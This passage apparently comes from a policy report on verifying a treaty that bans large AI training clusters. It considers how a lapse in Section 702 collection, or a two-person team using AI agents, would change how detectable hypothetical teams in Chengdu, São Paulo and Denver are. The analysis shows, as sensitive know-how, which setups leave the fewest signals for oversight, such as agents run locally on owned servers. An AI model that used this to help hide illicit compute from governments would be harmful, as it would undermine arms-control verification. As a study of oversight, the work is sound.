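Scher and colleagues' ratings of search methods partly support this order. For clusters of 100 chips, they rate interviews and other human sources as very useful to a government searching its own territory, but as something it cannot rely on abroad. They rate sting operations as very useful at home and give them no rating abroad. The ratings are judgements rather than test results, and they assume a treaty that makes such clusters illegal.

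### If Section 702 collection ends in March 2027

The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027, so a 90-day run that starts after 17 December 2026 will outlast it unless Congress renews the law first.

The loss would mainly affect the case in which US agencies suspect but cannot yet prove that the Chinese state is behind the Chengdu team. They could no longer use a directive to get the team's files from an American cloud company, and would need a Title I order, which requires evidence of that link. That case would drop from fourth place to about level with the teams that own their servers. If the agencies could prove state control, its ranking would barely change.

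The São Paulo team would see little difference, since a directive was unlikely to reach it anyway. But either foreign team's email and AI assistant accounts could also fall out of reach, wherever it kept its chips. American companies would be unlikely to help voluntarily, because the legal protection they have under existing directives would not cover any new help they gave. Nothing would change for the Denver team or for the Chinese agencies.

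### If the team shrinks to two people with AI agents

Shrinking a project from ten people to two reduces the number of pairs who might write to each other from 45 to one, and the number of possible informants from ten to two. Article IX of the draft treaty would have governments monitor the jobs of researchers who had worked on restricted topics. This might pick up several experienced people leaving their employers at the same time but would probably miss two newcomers.

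A team of two leaves hardware traces as large as a team of ten does, because it needs the same 64 chips, $400,000 and 80 kW. Where the team keeps the machines therefore matters more than it did for ten people. Its spending might even look more unusual, since the rent is about $200,000 per person instead of $41,000, although small AI companies with large computing bills are becoming common.

How much the government can learn then depends largely on where the agents run. If they run on an American AI company's servers, the company's logs may reveal more than the missing email would have, though for a Denver team the government would still need to suspect a crime and get a warrant.

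The pair could instead run a downloadable model on their own machines. If they gave one of the eight servers to the agents, the other seven would still perform about 1.5 × 10²³ training operations in 90 days, so the project would lose little training capacity. The office cases would then fall furthest in the ranking, because the sale of the servers and the electricity record would be almost the only evidence outside the building. The cloud cases would fall least, because the rental contract does not depend on how many people work on the project.
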